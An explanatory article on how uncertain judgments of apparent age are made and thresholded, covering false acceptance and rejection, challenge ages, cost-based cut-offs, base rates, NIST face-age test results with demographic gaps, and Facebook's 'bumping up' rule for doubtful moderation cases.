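# How AI systems should act on uncertain judgments of apparent age

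## Apparent age, the two kinds of error and where a threshold comes from

Apparent age is the age a human or a piece of software judges a person to be from appearance alone. It matters online because many rules about what people may see, buy or publish depend on a legal age, usually 18. Software can estimate age from a photograph of a face. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues point out in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) that this requires no identity document, which helps younger people who have none.

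Facial estimation is one form of age assurance, which covers any method of establishing someone's age or whether they are old enough. Age verification, in the strict sense, relies on an official document. Age inference uses records a service already holds, such as the age of an account, and self-declaration takes the user's word. Writers often blur these terms. In *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 85 publications and found "age verification" used for document checks, facial estimates, typed-in birth dates and plain access rules. They suggest describing any such system in four parts: the evidence, the component that evaluates it, the resulting claim about age, and the decision based on that claim. With apparent age, the decision is the hard step because someone has to make it from an uncertain claim.

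A face that most people would place somewhere between 16 and 22 can call for different decisions. If the person is holding up a phone at an age gate, the system must decide whether to let them in as an adult, and they can offer further proof. If somebody else uploads a photograph of them, the platform must decide whether its rules on pictures of children apply, and the person may not even know the photograph exists. If an image generator produced the face from a written request, the developer's software must either deliver the picture or withhold it, and there is no real person to ask.

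### True age and apparent age

Every real person has a true age, counted from their date of birth, and an apparent age, which may differ from it. Researchers measure apparent age by asking people to guess. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020) describes the APPA-REAL collection of almost 8,000 face images, in which about 38 people judged each picture and the average of their guesses had a standard error of only 0.3 years. A crowd can therefore agree closely on how old someone looks, but its estimate may still differ from the person's true age.

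Sometimes the relevant age is the apparent one. In *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 10,000 pictures for software that detects children. They told their two annotators to judge by appearance and not to look up who the person was, partly because many jurisdictions' laws on sexual images of children refer to apparent age. After discussion, the annotators agreed on all but 63 pictures. That is impressive, but most of the pictures were presumably far from the boundary, and some of the remaining disagreements were about the kind of face described above.

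A person in a wholly generated image has only an apparent age. In *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025) asked three image generators for realistic selfies of people of stated ages, then applied two age estimators to the results. Because the people had no birth dates, the researchers treated the age in the prompt as the true age, and the estimates differed from it by about 3 to 5 years on average. But a prompted age is only an instruction, which the generator may not follow. If a user asks for a woman of 25 and the generator returns a face that looks 15, there is no real woman whose documents could show that she is 25. This mismatch is common enough to matter. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of eight generators, reports that faces requested as 10 to 19 were often visually indistinguishable from faces requested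 as 20 to 39.

### What a single best guess hides

An age estimator usually reports one number, but many compute more than that. *FP-Age* (2021) describes a design in which the software assigns a probability to every year of age, then averages the ages, weighted by probability. The reasoning behind such designs is that neighbouring ages look alike. *Learning Expectation of Label Distribution for Facial Age and Attractiveness Estimation* (2020) observes that when people say someone is "around 25", they mean 24 and 26 as well. Other systems report the most probable age instead of the average, according to Rescorla and Cooper's (2025) comments on proposed state rules, *New York Office of the Attorney General's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE)*.

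Suppose the software gives our borderline face these probabilities:

| Age | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 15% | 15% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 10% |

The most likely age is 19 and the average is 18.9. There is a one-in-four chance that this person is under 18, but they would be classified as an adult if either number were compared with a limit of 18.

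The width of the spread matters as much as its centre. Bovo, Loukas and Davis (2026), in *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance*, trained models to estimate age from the backs of hands, as seen by the cameras of a virtual-reality headset. For each image the model outputs an average age μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures the width. If the spread has the shape of a normal (bell) curve, then

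P(18 or over) = 1 − Φ((18 − μ) / σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. Put in an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 2 years, and the chance that the person is a minor is 16%. With the same average and a standard deviation of 5, it is 34%. A system that kept only the "20" would treat these two people identically.

The spread is an estimate too and can be wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran six algorithms on self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina takes every day in nearly the same pose. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the estimates for consecutive days differed by 1.6 to 2.9 years on average, depending on the algorithm. All six also overestimated his age in nearly every picture. Averaging the estimates from many photographs would reduce the day-to-day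 variation but would not correct the overestimation.

### Two errors and a confusing name

A system that sorts people into minors and adults can make two kinds of error: judging a minor to be an adult (a false acceptance) and judging an adult to be a minor (a false rejection). A false refusal occurs when a false rejection leads a platform to remove lawful content or a generator to decline a legitimate request.

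Many sources speak of "false positives" instead, but in opposite senses. For Hanaoka and colleagues, a false positive is a minor who passes as an adult. For Kireev and colleagues, whose software looks for children, it is a picture without a child that the software marks as containing one. A "false positive rate of 5%" may therefore mean that 5% of minors passed as adults, or that 5% of pictures without a child were marked as containing one. New York's draft rules used the term in the NIST sense. Rescorla and Cooper called it confusing and asked the state to write "false accept" and "false reject".

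Even the clearer terms assume that only adults are allowed in. In a chat room for teenagers, the dangerous error is mistaking an adult for a 15-year-old. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) covers age fraud in both directions within one system, since some applicants gain by seeming older than 18 or 60 and others by seeming younger than 5.

The figure that developers quote most, mean absolute error, measures neither mistake. It is the average gap in years between estimated and true age, ignoring direction:

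MAE = (1/N) × Σ |estimated age − true age|, taken over N people.

An estimator that always guesses three years too low and one that always guesses three years too high both have a mean absolute error of three years. With a cut-off at 18, the first admits no minors but turns away everyone aged 18 to 20, while the second admits everyone aged 15 to 17 and turns away no adults. Hanaoka and colleagues call mean absolute error unsuitable for judging age checks because it does not count large overestimates.

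### Challenge ages and inconclusive results

Because estimates near the legal limit are unreliable in both directions, operators commonly set a challenge age above it, which is the estimated age a person must reach to pass without further checks. For a legal limit of 18, Hanaoka and colleagues give 25 as a common choice. The gap between the two ages, here seven years, is the buffer. In one update of NIST's tests, the best algorithm had a false acceptance rate of 1.7% at a challenge age of 25, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

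A buffer reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The hand study shows this trade-off because Bovo and colleagues applied three cut-offs to the same model. They set each cut-off as a minimum probability of being 18 or over and estimated which challenge age it matched.

| Required probability of being 18 or over | Approximate challenge age | Images of 16–17-year-olds accepted | Images of 18–19-year-olds rejected | Images of all adults rejected |
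|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77.5% | 23 | 22% | 50% | 26% |
| 92.3% | 28 | 6% | 86% | 52% |
| 96.0% | 31 | 0% | 95% | 63% |

The zero in the last row is not a guarantee, because the test group included only seven people aged 16 or 17. The effect on young adults is less doubtful. At the strictest setting, the model rejected 95% of images of 18- and 19-year-olds, compared with 7% of images of people over 50.

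How much harm such a rejection does depends on what follows it. A result is inconclusive when the system classifies the person as neither "adult" nor "minor". This happens when an image is unusable, and NIST's report cards on individual algorithms, such as NIST's *bynn 000* (2026), list the share of images for which the software could not compute an estimate. Rescorla and Cooper argue that a face estimated above the legal age but below the challenge age should also count as inconclusive, and that the user should then get another way to prove their age. They also warn that an operator can inflate its count of "successes" by including every returned estimate, even one that puts a 19-year-old at 16.

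The national ID system uses its margin to give applicants the benefit of the doubt, whereas an age gate with a buffer makes doubtful cases provide proof of age. The system accepts an applicant's declared age unless the estimate falls on the wrong side of a threshold by more than a tenth of that threshold, which at 18 means 1.8 years. Someone who declares an age of 19 goes to a human operator only if the software estimates their age at below 16.2.

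### Deriving the cut-off from the costs

Choosing between settings like those in the hand study requires a judgment of how bad each mistake is, which no estimator can supply. Given that judgment, a short calculation gives the cut-off. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general principle, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss in each case.

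Let p be the probability that the person is a minor, R the cost of a false rejection and A the cost of a false acceptance. Treating the person as a minor is a mistake only if they are an adult, so its expected cost is (1 − p)R. Treating them as an adult is a mistake only if they are a minor, and its expected cost is pA. The first is cheaper when

(1 − p)R < pA, which rearranges to p > R / (R + A).

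If a false acceptance is twenty times as bad as a false rejection, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The rule then treats someone as a minor even when the odds are 95 to 5 that they are an adult. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank refusing a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. At a ratio of a hundred to one, the cut-off drops to about 1%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. Kireev and colleagues used this standard when they asked annotators to apply the label "Child" wherever a child was more likely than not. That is sensible for describing pictures, but a platform that used it to decide removals would be treating the two errors as equally bad.

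The cut-off can be converted into a challenge age. Assuming a bell curve, the chance of being a minor falls to 4.8% when the estimated age is 1.67 standard deviations above 18. For the hand model, whose standard deviation Bovo and colleagues put at about 7.2 years, a ratio of twenty to one gives a challenge age of 30. At the same ratio, a more accurate estimator with a standard deviation of 4.2 years (a mean absolute error of about 3.3) would need a challenge age of only 25. These figures assume that the stated probabilities are right, and Bovo and colleagues say that theirs still need checking between 15 and 21, where accuracy matters most.

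We can also start with a choice of rule and work out how much worse one error must be than the other to justify it. Amazon's Rekognition service returns an age range for each face, and Kireev and colleagues tested two rules for using it. The lowest-age rule marked a picture as showing a child if the bottom of any range was under 18, while the midpoint rule did so only if the middle of a range was under 18. A face with a range of 16 to 24 therefore counts as a child under the first rule and an adult under the second. The lowest-age rule found 64.1% of the pictures with children and wrongly marked 5.1% of the others, compared with 61.0% and 2.5% for the midpoint rule. On their data, the lowest-age rule found about 52 more children and raised about 215 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing a child is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm.

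Elkan shows that people easily assign inconsistent losses to errors by measuring them from different baselines. R should therefore be how much worse it is to reject an adult than to accept that same adult, and A how much worse it is to accept a minor than to reject that same minor. Neither has to be in money, and only their ratio affects the cut-off.

Some readers will object to giving harm to a child any finite weight. The formula allows for this objection. As A grows without limit, the cut-off falls to zero, and nobody passes on appearance alone, because no estimate completely rules out a minor. An operator who lets anyone through on appearance has therefore accepted a finite ratio, whether or not they state it. A more practical difficulty is that A depends on the harm. Admitting a 17-year-old to a social feed and producing a sexual image of someone who looks 12 are different harms, and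 one cut-off for both would be wrong for at least one of them.

Suppose the system has a third option, which is to send a doubtful case to a second check that is always right but causes harm C through delay and lost privacy. Referral then does the least expected harm whenever C is below both pA and (1 − p)R. If A is twenty times R and C is a fifth of R, that covers every probability from 1% to 80%. A reliable second check that causes little delay or loss of privacy therefore justifies a very wide band of inconclusive results, which is why a shop or website can reasonably challenge people who are almost certainly adults. An image generator has no such check on the age of a person it has invented.

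### How many minors there are to begin with

The same error rates can produce very different results depending on the base rate, the share of minors among the people or images being judged. If a check with a false acceptance rate of 3% and a false rejection rate of 10% screens 1,000 people, 100 of them minors, it passes 3 minors and stops 97. It also stops 90 of the 900 adults, so adults make up 48% of the 187 people stopped.

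Suppose the same check screens 1,000 people, of whom only 10 are minors. On average it stops 9.7 of the minors and 99 adults, so the adult share of those stopped rises to about 91%. Kireev and colleagues collected pictures of people from the web, and 16.9% of the pictures the annotators agreed on showed a child. At that base rate, adults would make up about a third of those stopped. If nine out of ten complaints come from genuine adults, an operator cannot tell from this alone whether the software is poor or minors are rare.

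The base rate also affects where the threshold should be set. If passing a minor is twenty times as bad as rejecting an adult, the 3 minors who pass in the first group count as much as 60 false rejections, against 90 actual ones. In the second group, the expected 0.3 minors count as much as 6 false rejections, against 99 actual ones. The 4.8% rule is the same for both groups, but p is lower in the second because a face that looks 20 is less likely to belong to a minor where minors are few.

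Elkan gives the formula for correcting p when the base rate changes. If b is the old base rate and b′ the new one, the corrected probability is

p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′).

Suppose an estimator was trained on data in which half the people were minors, and it gives our borderline face a 30% chance of belonging to a minor. If a tenth of actual users are minors, the correct figure is about 4.5%, just under the twenty-to-one cut-off, and if one in a hundred is, it is 0.4%. An operator who doesn't correct for the share of minors among its users will turn away adults it should admit by its own weighting of the two errors.

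The formula holds only if the minors in the new population are like those in the old one. At an age gate they may not be, because the relevant minors are those who try to get in. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore weight each age's false acceptance rate by how many people are that age and how likely they are to try. As an illustration, they assume that 60% of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds, a model they call ad hoc and expect local analysts to replace. If the true pattern is similar, a false acceptance rate averaged evenly over all children will make a gate look safer than it is, because 17-year-olds are also the minors whom software most often misclassifies as adults.

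## How accurate face-based age estimation is: the NIST evaluation

NIST runs the main public test of software that estimates age from faces. It publishes error rates but does not certify products or set a pass mark, leaving operators and lawmakers to decide which error rates are acceptable.

### How the test works

Developers anywhere can submit an algorithm to NIST for free. NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs the developer never sees, and does not ask how it works. Hanaoka and colleagues describe four collections of US government photographs, totaling about eleven million.

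| Collection | Images | How officials took them | Main use in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | At US consular offices in Mexico | Comparison with a 2014 test |
| Office ("application") | 1.1 million | At immigration interviews, with proper lighting | False acceptance, sex and region of birth |
| Border | 2.7 million | By webcam, under time pressure | Effect of image quality |
| Police | 1.5 million | After arrests | Average error on standardised portraits |

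Each picture comes with a date of birth (only the year, for police photographs), so NIST can compare every estimate with a true age. It then calculates an error rate for each combination of true age x and challenge age y:

False acceptance(x, y) = x-year-olds estimated at y or over ÷ all x-year-olds tested, for x below the legal age.

False rejection(x, y) = x-year-olds estimated below y ÷ all x-year-olds tested, for x at or above the legal age.

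NIST's (2026) report cards for individual algorithms use the same definitions. A false acceptance rate of 5% for (17, 25) means that the software estimates five in every hundred 17-year-olds to be 25 or older.

Under the second formula, a 20-year-old whose age the software correctly estimates as 20 still counts as a false rejection if the challenge age is 25. Hanaoka and colleagues considered discounting such cases, on the grounds that young adults should expect to be checked. They decided against it because the buffer exists only to make up for imperfect software.

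The test covers the estimator, not a whole age check, in which a user might retake a bad photograph. It also includes few selfies. NIST's Patrick Grother acknowledged this limitation at a March 2026 workshop, according to Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem*. He also presented data showing that estimates are sensitive to changes in how a person appears on camera.

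### From the first round to 2026

The first round, in May 2024, covered six algorithms, from Dermalog, Incode, Neurotechnology, ROC, Unissey and Yoti. For people aged 18 to 24, Hanaoka and colleagues found average errors ranging from 2.3 years (ROC on police photographs) to 5.1 years (Dermalog and Yoti on border photographs). NIST said when it announced the results that none of the six clearly outperformed the others.

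On the visa photographs, which allowed a direct comparison with 2014, the lowest mean absolute error had fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1. But even the most improved algorithm was more accurate than the 2014 leader on only 61% of the pictures.

At a challenge age of 25, the first-round algorithms accepted between 4.7% and 35.3% of 17-year-olds in the office photographs. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST* lists the same two figures as the lowest and highest scores in NIST's "Challenge 25" ranking. The ranking therefore appears to measure how often algorithms accept 17-year-olds, the hardest minors to classify correctly, with equal weight for both sexes and six regions of birth.

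Dermalog's latest algorithm achieved the lowest score, the 1.7% mentioned earlier, in May 2026, with a margin of one percentage point either way, according to Biometric Update. The August 2025 update by Hanaoka and colleagues, which covers 33 algorithms, already included an Idemia algorithm that scored 1.9%. The best score improved a great deal between 2024 and 2025, but the change since then is too small to distinguish from chance.

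Which algorithm ranks first depends on the task. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reports that in August 2025 Idemia had the lowest false acceptance rate at challenge age 25, while Yoti had the lowest average error at ages 13 to 16. In May 2026, Dermalog had the lowest false acceptance rate, but Entrust's Onfido algorithm had the lowest false rejection rate NIST had yet recorded, 6.0% for women. According to *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (Singal, 2026), the ranking changes with the weighting of ages, demographics, image resolution and the threshold.

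With so many rankings, a developer can usually find one to advertise. Bynn Intelligence (2026) announced in July that its new algorithm ranked first for true positive rate at ages 13 to 16. A true positive rate measures correct answers on only one side of an age threshold. Shifting every estimate in the same direction can raise it, so it means little without the error rate on the other side.

### Why average error is a poor guide

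The table below compares five algorithms from the August 2025 update by Hanaoka and colleagues, all tested on office photographs. The second column gives the mean absolute error for people aged 18 to 24. The columns after it give the percentage of people of each true age whom the software estimated to be 25 or over.

| Algorithm | Average error (years) | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
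| Idemia 002 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| Innovatrics 001 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| ROC 001 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 6.8 | 10.4 | 18.7 | 27.7 |
| Czech Technical University 001 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 | 17.3 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
| Neurotechnology 001 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 20.1 | 24.3 | 30.2 |

Innovatrics's algorithm has a lower average error than Idemia's but accepts two and a half times as many 17-year-olds. The last three algorithms have the same average error, yet their acceptance rates for 17-year-olds range from 6.8% to 16.9%, and their rates for 14-year-olds differ more than tenfold. Acceptances at ages 18 to 20 are errors only where the legal age is 21. Where it is 18, those columns show how few young adults the algorithms accept. Idemia's would send 90% of 20-year-olds to a further check.

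One reason for the mismatch is that how well a challenge age of 25 works depends on rare, large errors, which barely affect an average. If Innovatrics's errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age, an average error of 2.3 years would mean a standard deviation of about 2.9. Someone aged 17 and a half would then look 25 or over about once in 200 times. The measured rate for 17-year-olds is about ten times that. Hanaoka (2025) points out in *FATE* that error distributions can be lopsided, and pooling groups whose ages the software misjudges by different amounts also adds large errors. A challenge age calculated from an average error and a bell curve may therefore be too low.

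Another reason is that errors in one age group can cancel errors in another. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* reports how a model from the team behind India's national ID system performed on AgeDB, a public collection of celebrity photographs. On average, its estimates were only 0.08 years too low across all ages, but they were 4.8 years too high for people under 20 and 3.7 years too low for people aged 60 and over. This pattern is common, because when a person's age is hard to estimate, an answer closer to the middle of the range keeps the model's average error down. At an age gate of 18, overestimating young people's ages can let minors through.

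Training can also leave large errors uncorrected. Late in its training, the Indian model's penalty for an error of e years approaches

1 − exp(−e² / 18).

The formula gives a penalty of 0.39 for an error of 3 years, 0.97 for 8 years and 0.9997 for 12 years. The penalty for estimating a 17-year-old's age as 29 is therefore barely higher than for estimating it as 25. The designers had a good reason for this, since many huge errors in their data come from wrongly recorded birth dates. But the formula also puts little extra weight on the large overestimates that let minors pass an age check despite a buffer.

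Some of the error is consistent across photographs of the same person. NIST also tested software that was given an earlier photograph of the person and their age when it was taken. Hanaoka reports that this cut Idemia's average error from 3.0 years to 2.0 and Neurotechnology's from 5.5 to 3.6. An age gate has no such photograph of a first-time user, and if the software consistently overestimates a particular 16-year-old's age, a second attempt will probably produce another overestimate.

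### Moving the cut-off from 18 to 25 to 31

With a cut-off at exactly 18, a 17-year-old passes whenever the software slightly overestimates their age. An estimator with an average error of 2.4 years, close to the best in NIST's tests, would accept 43% of people aged 17 and a half if its errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age. To get that below 25%, its average error would have to fall to about seven months. Three of the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 update accepted more than a third of 17-year-olds even at a challenge age of 25, and lowering the cut-off to 18 could only increase that share.

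Figures that look much better are often averages that include younger children. In the Indian test, a cutoff at exactly 18 gave a false acceptance rate of 5.67%, and a margin of 1.8 years reduced it to 2.15%. Those rates cover everyone under 18, including babies, whom the software almost never mistakes for adults. If the test had equal numbers of children at each age, 5.67% of all minors would be about as many children as one year group. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* cautions that rates for ages near the limit alone would be higher.

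For the first-round algorithms, Hanaoka and colleagues calculated the challenge age needed to keep false acceptance of 17-year-olds within three limits.

| Algorithm | 10% limit | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incode | 23 | 25 | 29 |
| ROC | 26 | 27 | 30 |
| Yoti | 26 | 28 | 32 |
| Dermalog | 26 | 28 | 32 |
| Unissey | 27 | 29 | 32 |
| Neurotechnology | 28 | 30 | 33 |

At the usual challenge age of 25, only one of the six algorithms accepted 5% or fewer of 17-year-olds. Yoti's algorithm accepted 11% of them with a challenge age of 25, 4% with 28, and still more than 1% with 31. As the challenge age rose from 25 to 28 to 31, the share of adults it sent to a further check rose from 8.2% to 13.7% to 19.9%.

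Those adult figures give equal weight to every year of age from 18 to 71. A perfect estimator would therefore send 13.0% of adults (everyone aged 18 to 24) to a further check at a challenge age of 25, and 24.1% at 31. Most of the inconvenience comes from this buffer between 18 and the challenge age, which better software will not remove. Yoti's 8.2% is lower than a perfect estimator's because its algorithm estimated many young adults to be 25 or over, the same tendency that let 17-year-olds through. Idemia's first algorithm, which accepted far fewer 17-year-olds, sent 13.0% of adults to a further check at 25 and 25.0% at 31. All these percentages would be much higher on a service with mostly young users. The Australian trial measured such rejections for each year of age.

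NIST gives the name "ineffectiveness" to the weighted false acceptance rate described earlier:

Ineffectiveness(T) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ FAᵢ(T) / Σ wᵢ pᵢ,

where T is the challenge age, wᵢ the share of the population aged i, pᵢ the likelihood that someone of that age tries to get in, and FAᵢ the false acceptance rate at that age. These weights should make 17-year-olds count most, but the published numbers appear to do the reverse. Yoti's first algorithm accepted 1.8%, 3.3%, 6.8% and 11.0% of people aged 14, 15, 16 and 17 at a challenge age of 25. With the weights as described, the combined rate is about 9%. NIST's table gives 2.9%, which is the result if 14-year-olds count most and each later year counts about a third as much as the one before. The same reversal reproduces the published figures for all six first-round algorithms, and the probable cause is a slip in the exponent of the printed formula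 for pᵢ.

The trade site PPC Land illustrates the benefit of a higher challenge age with Yoti's ineffectiveness scores, which fall from 0.029 at a challenge age of 25 to 0.003 at 31. Those scores mainly describe 14-year-olds, so an operator worried about 17-year-olds should use the age-by-age rates instead.

### Sex and region of birth

The averages above combine groups with very different error rates. In the August 2025 update, 30 of the 33 algorithms estimated girls aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or over more often than boys of the same age. The rates were 0.9% for girls and 0.2% for boys with Idemia's second algorithm, and 5.6% and 0.8% with Yoti's third. In the first round, average errors were higher for women than for men in almost every comparison. The Indian team also found higher errors for women, with the widest gap between the ages of 15 and 20.

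Hanaoka and colleagues used country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. They grouped 34 countries into six regions and left out countries with a long history of immigration from other continents, such as the United Kingdom, France and the United States. They chose not to estimate skin tone from the pictures because the camera and lighting affect how it appears, and because an age estimator may respond to many other features, such as cheekbones or eyelids. The results therefore describe people born in countries such as Nigeria or Poland, and apply only indirectly to a teenager of Nigerian descent born in London.

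Neurotechnology's algorithm had the largest gap in the first round. At a challenge age of 25, it accepted 6% of 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe and 84% of those born in West Africa. Dermalog's algorithm showed the opposite pattern among young women, accepting 31% of 17-year-olds born in Eastern Europe and 7% of those born in West Africa. Hanaoka and colleagues expected such differences between algorithms, because developers train on their own collections of pictures and models tend to do worse on groups that are scarce in the training data.

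An algorithm with a low average error can still have a large gap in error rates between demographic groups. Innovatrics's second algorithm had one of the lowest average errors in the August 2025 update and accepted 4.8% of 17-year-olds overall. But it accepted 17% of young women born in East Africa, 1.4% of those born in East Asia and none of the East European men in the sample.

NIST summarises such differences with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is the average difference between every pair of groups, divided by twice the overall mean, so 0 means equal rates and a higher score means less equal ones. For 17-year-old men, Idemia's second algorithm scored 0.75 with rates from 0% to 3%, while Neurotechnology's first scored 0.45 with rates from 6% to 84%. The coefficient measures relative inequality, so a few errors can produce a high score when every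 rate is close to zero. The smallest group of 17-year-olds, West African men, had 316 pictures in the first round, so 3% is fewer than ten of them. For a child-protection decision, the rate in the worst group is more informative than the coefficient.

### Whether newer algorithms narrow the gaps

Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms. Innovatrics and Cognitec, for example, had reduced their average errors for women born in East Africa. But a lower average error does not always mean fewer false acceptances, and the results for successive versions in the August 2025 update by Hanaoka and colleagues are more mixed. The figures below show the percentage of 14-to-17-year-olds whom four developers' algorithms accepted at a challenge age of 25.

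| Developer (versions) | Boys, older | Girls, older | Boys, newer | Girls, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoti (001, 003) | 1.2 | 9.0 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| ROC (000, 001) | 4.1 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Neurotechnology (000, 001) | 24.8 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Dermalog (001, 002) | 5.1 | 11.2 | 3.4 | 16.7 |

Yoti's gap between girls and boys shrank from 7.8 percentage points to 4.8, but girls were still about seven times as likely as boys to pass. ROC's gap shrank slightly in percentage points but grew as a ratio, because the rate for boys fell by a larger proportion. Dermalog's second version was better for boys and worse for girls.

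Neurotechnology also reduced its largest regional gap. Its second version accepted 10% of 17-year-old West African men, down from 84%, and 12% of East African men, down from 76%. The rate for East Asian men stayed at about 37%, so they became the worst-served group. These results show that a developer can correct such a gap quickly. But an operator that tested the old version for bias would learn little about the new one, so it needs to repeat the test with every update.

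### Image quality

Groups can also differ in the cameras and lighting available to them. NIST's border photographs show how much this might matter. They cover the same kinds of people as the office photographs, but they have lower contrast and the head is often turned. Incode's first-round algorithm accepted 3.3% of girls aged 14 to 17 in office photographs and 17.7% in border photographs, going from the lowest rate of the six algorithms to the fourth lowest. For boys, its rate rose from 0.6% to 6.5%. Four of the six algorithms did worse on the border photographs, while those from Unissey and Neurotechnology did somewhat better.

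Age estimates for the same person also change from moment to moment. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the six algorithms on the frames of a one-minute phone video of Grother. The estimates varied even while he sat nearly still, and varied more when he talked or changed expression. Results from studio-quality portraits therefore don't show how a developer's software will perform on a phone in a dim room. According to PPC Land, NIST began in 2026 to break down results by the number of pixels between the eyes, which should help operators find the results that best match their own cameras.

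### How one buffer can suit one group and fail another

A challenge age is the same for everyone, but the errors in age estimates can differ between groups. For example, estimates for two groups might both have a standard deviation of 3 years, but the software is right on average for group A and guesses three years too high on average for group B. The results below assume that the errors follow a bell curve.

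| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 17½, accepted at challenge age 25 | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Aged 25, rejected at challenge age 25 | 50% | 16% |
| Aged 17½, accepted at challenge age 28 | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Aged 25, rejected at challenge age 28 | 84% | 50% |

With a challenge age of 25, group B's minors get about a tenth of the protection that group A's get. Raising the challenge age to 28 gives group B's minors the protection group A's had at 25, but sends 84% of group A's 25-year-olds to a further check. Under any single challenge age, the two groups are treated differently. The bias that leaves group B's minors less protected also means its adults face fewer further checks, so complaints about rejected adults and about admitted children may come from different communities using the same system.

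An average error rate can conceal large differences between groups. At a challenge age of 25, Innovatrics's second algorithm accepts 4.8% of 17-year-olds overall, which would meet an operator's target of at most 5%. But its rate for young women born in East Africa is more than three times that target. Operators could set the buffer to meet the target for the worst-served group, but they would then challenge more adults in other groups unnecessarily. Using different thresholds for different groups raises legal and moral questions as well as technical ones. Developers can avoid this dilemma by reducing the bias itself.

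### Asking only whether someone is an adult

If an age gate needs only a yes or no, a developer could train software to classify faces directly as minor or adult. An ordinary estimator learns by reducing the gap between estimated and true age. Estimating a 17-year-old as 20 therefore counts the same in training as estimating a 47-year-old as 50, although only the first error affects an age check. A direct classifier learns from pictures labeled "minor" or "adult" and gives each face a probability p of being a minor. A common penalty is −log(p) for each minor and −log(1 − p) for each adult, which gives the largest penalties to confident mistakes about which side of 18 someone is on. The developer can also multiply the penalty for minors if false acceptances are worse than false rejections.

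In principle, an estimator that gave accurate probabilities for every age would do as well as a classifier, because adding up the probabilities below 18 gives the same p. The classifier's advantage is over systems that give only a single best guess. Christopher Gaul, a research scientist at Cognitec, likewise argued at the March 2026 workshop for judging by that probability rather than by the estimated age. The classifier's drawbacks are that it needs a separate output for each legal age and that it gives a five-year-old and someone a day short of 18 the same label, although the second looks just like many of the adults.

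After NIST's first round, Hanaoka and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence yet that a yes-or-no classifier could beat an age estimator. Developers could submit a separate yes-or-no function, but the researchers found that five of the six had simply compared their estimated age with the threshold. Unissey's function seemed much better than its estimator, accepting 7.4% of girls aged 14 to 17 in office photographs instead of 12.7%. This was because the function accepted people above 25 rather than at or above 25. Since Unissey's estimates are whole numbers, the real challenge age was 26.

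Later evidence is limited. According to Biometric Update, Gaul said that Cognitec's over-18 detector wrongly flags fewer adults as minors than its age estimator does. This is the developer's own claim, and it doesn't include how often each product accepts minors as adults, so the detector might simply be more lenient. Kireev and colleagues compared three child detectors, including a commercial age estimator, and the best found 75.3% of the pictures with children. They conclude that the task is hard, but their comparison does not isolate the effect of training a system to distinguish adults from minors.

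A fair comparison would set both kinds of software to accept the same share of 17-year-olds and then count the adults each rejects. NIST made this possible in 2025 by changing the yes-or-no function to return a score. Hanaoka also asked developers to submit this function only if it does more than compare an estimated age with a threshold.

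## Human reviewers and Facebook's rule for doubtful cases

Unlike an age gate, a moderator reviewing a sexual image usually cannot ask the person in it for proof of age and has to judge from the picture whether that person is a minor. In March 2022 the New York Times reported that Facebook told its reviewers to "err on the side of an adult" when they were unsure, which is the opposite of how a challenge age works.

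### "Bumping up"

Facebook uses software called PhotoDNA to find copies of known child abuse images. The software converts each picture into a string of numbers and looks for close matches in a database. Krishna (2021) reports in *Internet.gov* that Hany Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA, puts its error rate at about one in fifty billion. But PhotoDNA cannot classify new images, so human reviewers do this. Most were contractors who at the time earned about $20 an hour and reviewed thousands of images a week.

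In 2019 and 2020, Krishna, then a law student writing about a proposed US law on child sexual abuse material, interviewed three current and former Facebook reviewers. Reviewers had to decide whether an image broke Facebook's rules and whether the company should report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse that passes reports to the police. To decide on reporting, they assigned the person to an age category and rated how abusive the activity was. If they couldn't readily tell a minor from an adult, they had to choose "adult" under a policy called "bumping up". All three interviewees disagreed with the policy, which Krishna's article described a year before the Times did.

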